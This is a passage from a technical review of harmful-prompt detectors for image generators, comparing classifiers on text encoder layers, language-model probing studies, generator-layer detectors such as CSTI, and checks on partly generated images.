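| mBERT, separate model | 181.8 million | 89.2% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 13.1% |
| mE5, separate model | 282.0 million | 90.7% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B in Z-Image-Turbo | 5.8 million | 93.0% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B in Qwen-Image | 6.8 million | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 in HunyuanImage 2.1 | 6.8 million | 93.6% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 4.9% |
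| Qwen3-8B in FLUX.2 klein | 15.8 million | 93.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 4.9% |
| InternVL3.5 in InternVL-U | 7.4 million | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 3.8% |

The classifiers on the image models' own encoders did better on every measure in the table. They also caught between 95.1% and 98.8% of the harmful prompts overall, 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points more than mE5 did. The most likely reason is size, since the encoders have billions of parameters and the separate models have a few hundred million. Another possible reason is that the labels came from Qwen3.7-Plus, so classifiers built on Qwen encoders may label borderline cases as it does.

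The false alarm rates are several times higher than AEIOU's 0.85% on filtered COCO captions. The tests differ too much to rank the detectors by these rates, but harmless prompts near the boundary with harmful ones are probably much harder to classify than ordinary captions.

None of this concerns depth. All five classifiers read the encoder's output, and the paper reports no comparison of encoder layers.

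The paper's headline safety rate, 97.9% to 98.8%, is for the whole InGuard system, which adds two components after the classifier. One edits the encoder's output for moderately risky prompts, and the other inspects the unfinished image. Every refused request counts as safe, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Without any guard, the five models scored between 44% and 57%. A conventional combination of mE5 and a filter on finished images scored between 97.0% and 98.8%, almost the same as InGuard. The two systems differed more on harmless requests. InGuard blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of them, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the conventional system.

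### Where language models separate harmful text

Studies of language models outside image generation only partly support the idea that harmful meaning is easiest to read some way before the last layer. The idea is plausible because a language model learns to predict the next token, and its last layers have to prepare that prediction.

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at every layer of four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 400 social media posts from one collection and 600 from another, half of them about self-harm. The best layer was always the last or second to last, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82 on the first collection and 0.92 to 0.97 on the second.

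In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) tested eight smaller language models on regulatory violations, hate speech and other unsafe text. For each kind of text, they computed a linear discriminant direction at every layer from 500 examples and chose the layer with the highest AUROC on another 100. Their curves mostly have a broad plateau, although they describe the chosen layer as the one where safe and unsafe text are furthest apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the AUROC for unsafe requests about education was 0.97 by layer 6, 0.99 at layers 13 to 15 and 0.98 at the last layer, 28. For ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate speech, it peaked at 0.83 in layer 13 and ended at 0.81.

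In the four models of this kind, which generate text one token at a time, the last layer scored at most 0.05 below the best layer on each of the five plotted test sets. If the encoders of new image models behave the same way, a filter would gain little from reading an inner layer.

Both groups tested versions of Llama 3.2 3B, so the difference between a late peak and a plateau must come largely from the texts and the measurements. One possible factor is the size of the hidden states, which usually grows with depth because each layer adds to the running sum. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros did not rescale them and used a probe that minimises

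$$\sum_i \mathrm{loss}\big(y_i,\; w \cdot h_i + b\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of post $i$. The second term penalises large weights. If the hidden states at one layer are $s$ times larger, weights that are $s$ times smaller give the same predictions, and the penalty shrinks by a factor of $s^2$. The penalty therefore restrains the probe less at layers with larger hidden states, which could move the peak. Standardising each layer first, as Theodoridis and colleagues did, would remove this effect.

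The best layer also depends on the measure used. In the second self-harm collection, the direction between the two groups' averages separated them best at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B, by 2.20 standard deviations compared with 2.08 at layer 27. The full probe kept improving until layer 27. Unlike the difference between averages, it can combine weak signals from many directions.

### What a late rise in toxicity means

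Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, studied toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. They used 5,000 pairs of sentences, each a toxic sentence and its detoxified version. At each layer, they took the direction between the two groups' averages and measured how far toxic sentences lay along it. This distance rose most steeply at layer 22, near the end, where a linear probe was 90.0% accurate. In Llama 3.2 1B, the steepest rise came at layer 14 of 16.

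But a probe could already detect toxicity in the early layers of both models. The steep rise in the score may come many layers after the information becomes readable. The score also depends on the size of the hidden states, so part of the rise could be due to their general growth.

Palit and colleagues chose paired sentences to stop the probe from relying on keywords. But detoxifying a sentence usually means replacing its rude words, so the pairs may differ mainly in those words. Their own analysis also suggests that the probe may rely on keywords. They replaced part of the model's computation with sparse features, similar to those in CLEAR's autoencoder, and traced which of them raised the toxicity score. Two features from the first layer accounted for most of the effect. One responded to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to strong swear words and slurs.

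The results from Ermellino and colleagues show the same problem even more clearly. In BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, the AUROC was already 0.97 for education and 0.98 for human resources at layer 0, so deeper layers had little room to improve. Layer 0 appears to be the word vectors before any attention. On ToxiGen, where the harm is less tied to single words, BERT started at 0.73 and ended at 0.79.

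### Directions change between layers

A probe trained at one layer may not work at another. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros compared the self-harm directions at different layers by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average cosine was 0.76 to 0.92 between neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of a model.

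They conclude that an early direction does not transfer to late layers, but they don't report testing one as a classifier there. Some of the early direction does seem to survive, since two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude. Even so, anyone who compares layers should train a new probe at each one. If directions in T5 change as much between layers, the single autoencoder that CLEAR uses for all layers would need different features for the same concept at different depths.

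### A hint about training objectives

The curves from Ermellino and colleagues are also relevant to the contrast between CLIP, whose last layers separate harmful prompts less well, and T5, whose later layers do best. Three of their eight models (BGE, GTE and UAE) are embedding models, trained to give related texts similar vectors, much as CLIP is trained to match captions with images. BERT, like T5, learned mainly by filling in missing words.

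| Model | Social media: best layer | Social media: last layer | Education: best layer | Education: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| BGE-base | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| GTE-large | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| UAE-large | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

All three embedding models lost separability in their last layers, while BERT hardly did. This fits the idea that a matching objective makes the last layers discard information that a probe could use. It is only weak evidence, because the models also differ in training data and, in some cases, size. If the idea is right, language model encoders should resemble T5 more than CLIP because, like T5, they learned by predicting text.

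### Why these results may not carry over

Most of the language models in these studies are smaller than the encoders in the new image models, and the researchers tested them on texts such as social media posts and chat requests rather than image descriptions. Offensive language also differs from harmful image content, since a calm description of a mutilated body contains no insult and an insult may produce a harmless picture.

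The token position that researchers read also matters. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained their probes on the last token, as did Palit and colleagues, but the image generator receives vectors for many positions. Some image models also wrap the prompt in a chat template, so the last token may be a fixed marker. Like CLIP's end token, such a marker could draw on the whole prompt, but it is trained for a different purpose than CLIP's token.

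A readable signal may not affect the picture either. When Palit and colleagues removed the features that contributed only to the toxicity score, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's most likely next word never changed. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word always changed that word but barely changed the score. A language model can therefore represent toxicity that doesn't affect its next word, and that toxicity could also have no effect on the pictures made by an image generator that uses the model's hidden states.

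Ermellino and colleagues claim to have shown that their direction has a causal role, but their test can't show this. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the probe's unit direction $\hat{w} = w/\|w\|$ from the hidden states of unsafe prompts and gave the result back to the same probe:

$$w \cdot (h - \alpha \hat{w}) + b = (w \cdot h + b) - \alpha \|w\|$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the probe must change its answer, whatever the language model does with that direction.

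### Layers inside the generator

Direct measurements by layer do exist for the generators of some newer image models. Many generators compute each step twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This is called classifier-free guidance. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use the difference as a safety signal. At step $t$, they take the hidden states from one layer in both computations and subtract them:

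$$D_t = H_t^{\text{prompt}} - H_t^{\text{empty}}$$

For each number in these vectors, they compute the average and the root mean square over all image positions. The root mean square measures the size of the difference regardless of sign. They do this at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and train a logistic regression on the combined results. The training set for each concept contains 144 examples of the concept, 256 harmless examples and no attacks. They call the method CSTI.

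Detection rates varied widely by layer. At a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, CSTI detected 73.6% of the nudity prompts at the earliest layer examined in SDXL and 97.6% at the middle block. For violence on Z-Image, detection rose from 42.4% at layer 0 to 95.5% at layer 14. The best layer varied with the generator and the concept, but intermediate layers generally did well.

These curves can't be compared directly with those for text encoders. Both computations start from the same unfinished image, so their difference is zero until the prompt influences them. In generators built as transformers, such as Z-Image's, CSTI also uses only the vectors at image positions. A low score at layer 0 may just mean that little of the prompt's meaning has reached those positions, even if it is already readable in the prompt's own vectors.

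The best-layer figures may also be slightly optimistic, because they equal the averages over the test collections in the paper's main results, and the paper describes no separate set of prompts for choosing the layer.

Li and colleagues compared CSTI with six other detectors on five generators. Each range below covers all five generators, with nudity and violence weighted equally.

| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught at 5% false positives |
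|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | the prompt | 25% |
| GuardT2I | the text encoder's output | 40% to 42% |
| Latent Guard | the text encoder's output | 40% to 43% |
| DAG | the generator's attention maps | 43% to 60% |
| Wukong | the generator's hidden states in early steps | 76% to 87% |
| IGD | the noise that the generator predicts | 76% to 91% |
| CSTI | the effect of the prompt on one generator layer | 92% to 96% |

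This evidence for reading the generator instead of the prompt is weaker than it looks, because the comparison omits the most relevant baseline, a logistic regression on the text encoder's hidden states trained on the same 400 examples. That baseline would have shown whether the generator adds anything. The comparison also omits AEIOU and SafeGuider, the two strongest detectors that read the text encoder. Much of what CSTI detects may be the prompt itself, since it caught 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts from step 5 alone, when the picture is still mostly noise.

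Li and colleagues also ran the detectors on 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. The NSFW Text Classifier, a text-only filter, wrongly flagged 38.43% of them. This is its false positive rate, not its detection rate. CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers had first adapted the trainable detectors, including CSTI, with 200 prompts from the same benchmark, but ran the text classifier as released.

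There is less evidence on individual attention heads in the generator. InGuard describes SafeRoPE, an earlier method for transformer-based generators that changes the position signals in heads critical for safety. This edit tests where unsafe content can be suppressed, but a probe might read the content better from other heads. DAG uses attention for detection, but it did worse than the other generator-based methods in the comparison above.

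### What the unfinished image can reveal

The same prompt can produce a harmful image in one model and a harmless one in another. RevGen's pornographic prompts produced pornographic images 30.5% of the time on FLUX.2 klein and 76.9% on HunyuanImage 2.1. A classifier that uses only the prompt has to predict whether the image will be harmful. InGuard's prompt classifiers flagged between 35% and 47% of the requests that would have produced a safe image without any guard, and mE5 flagged a similar share. Some of those flags may be correct under a policy that forbids the request itself, but they are mistakes if only the image matters. Prompts without gore can also produce gory images, as 3.2% of them did on InternVL-U.

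CSTI doesn't try to exploit this advantage, because Li and colleagues want it to stop risky prompts whether or not the picture would be harmful. InGuard's third component does. It estimates the finished image partway through generation, using the way that these generators learn to remove noise. In training, an unfinished image $x_t$ is a mixture of pure noise $x_0$ and a finished image $x_1$, and the generator learns to predict the difference $v$ between them:

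$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0$$

Substituting $x_0 = x_1 - v$ in the first equation gives

$$x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

The generator has already predicted $v$, so computing the estimate takes only a multiplication and an addition. Errors in the prediction carry over to the estimate, but on Z-Image-Turbo it shows recognisable scenes within the first few steps. A separate image classifier with 88.6 million parameters then checks the estimate for pornography, gore and protected characters. Almost halfway through generation, its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of a classifier run on the finished picture.

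A check made during image generation can stop a request only after some steps have run. CSTI produces its result after 15 of 50 steps, which took 1.9 seconds on SDXL and 23.5 seconds on Z-Image with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Stopping there saved 61% to 72% of the time needed for a full image across the five generators. InGuard's image check avoids 50% to 56% of the steps when it stops a request. A probe on the text encoder takes milliseconds and can stop a request before any steps run.

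These savings apply only to requests that the detector stops. If it stopped 1 request in 100, CSTI would reduce a service's total generation time by about 0.7% at most, so saving computation is a weak reason to check during generation. Better accuracy would be a stronger reason, and it is most plausible for detectors that judge the partly generated image, because the prompt alone doesn't determine what the image will show.
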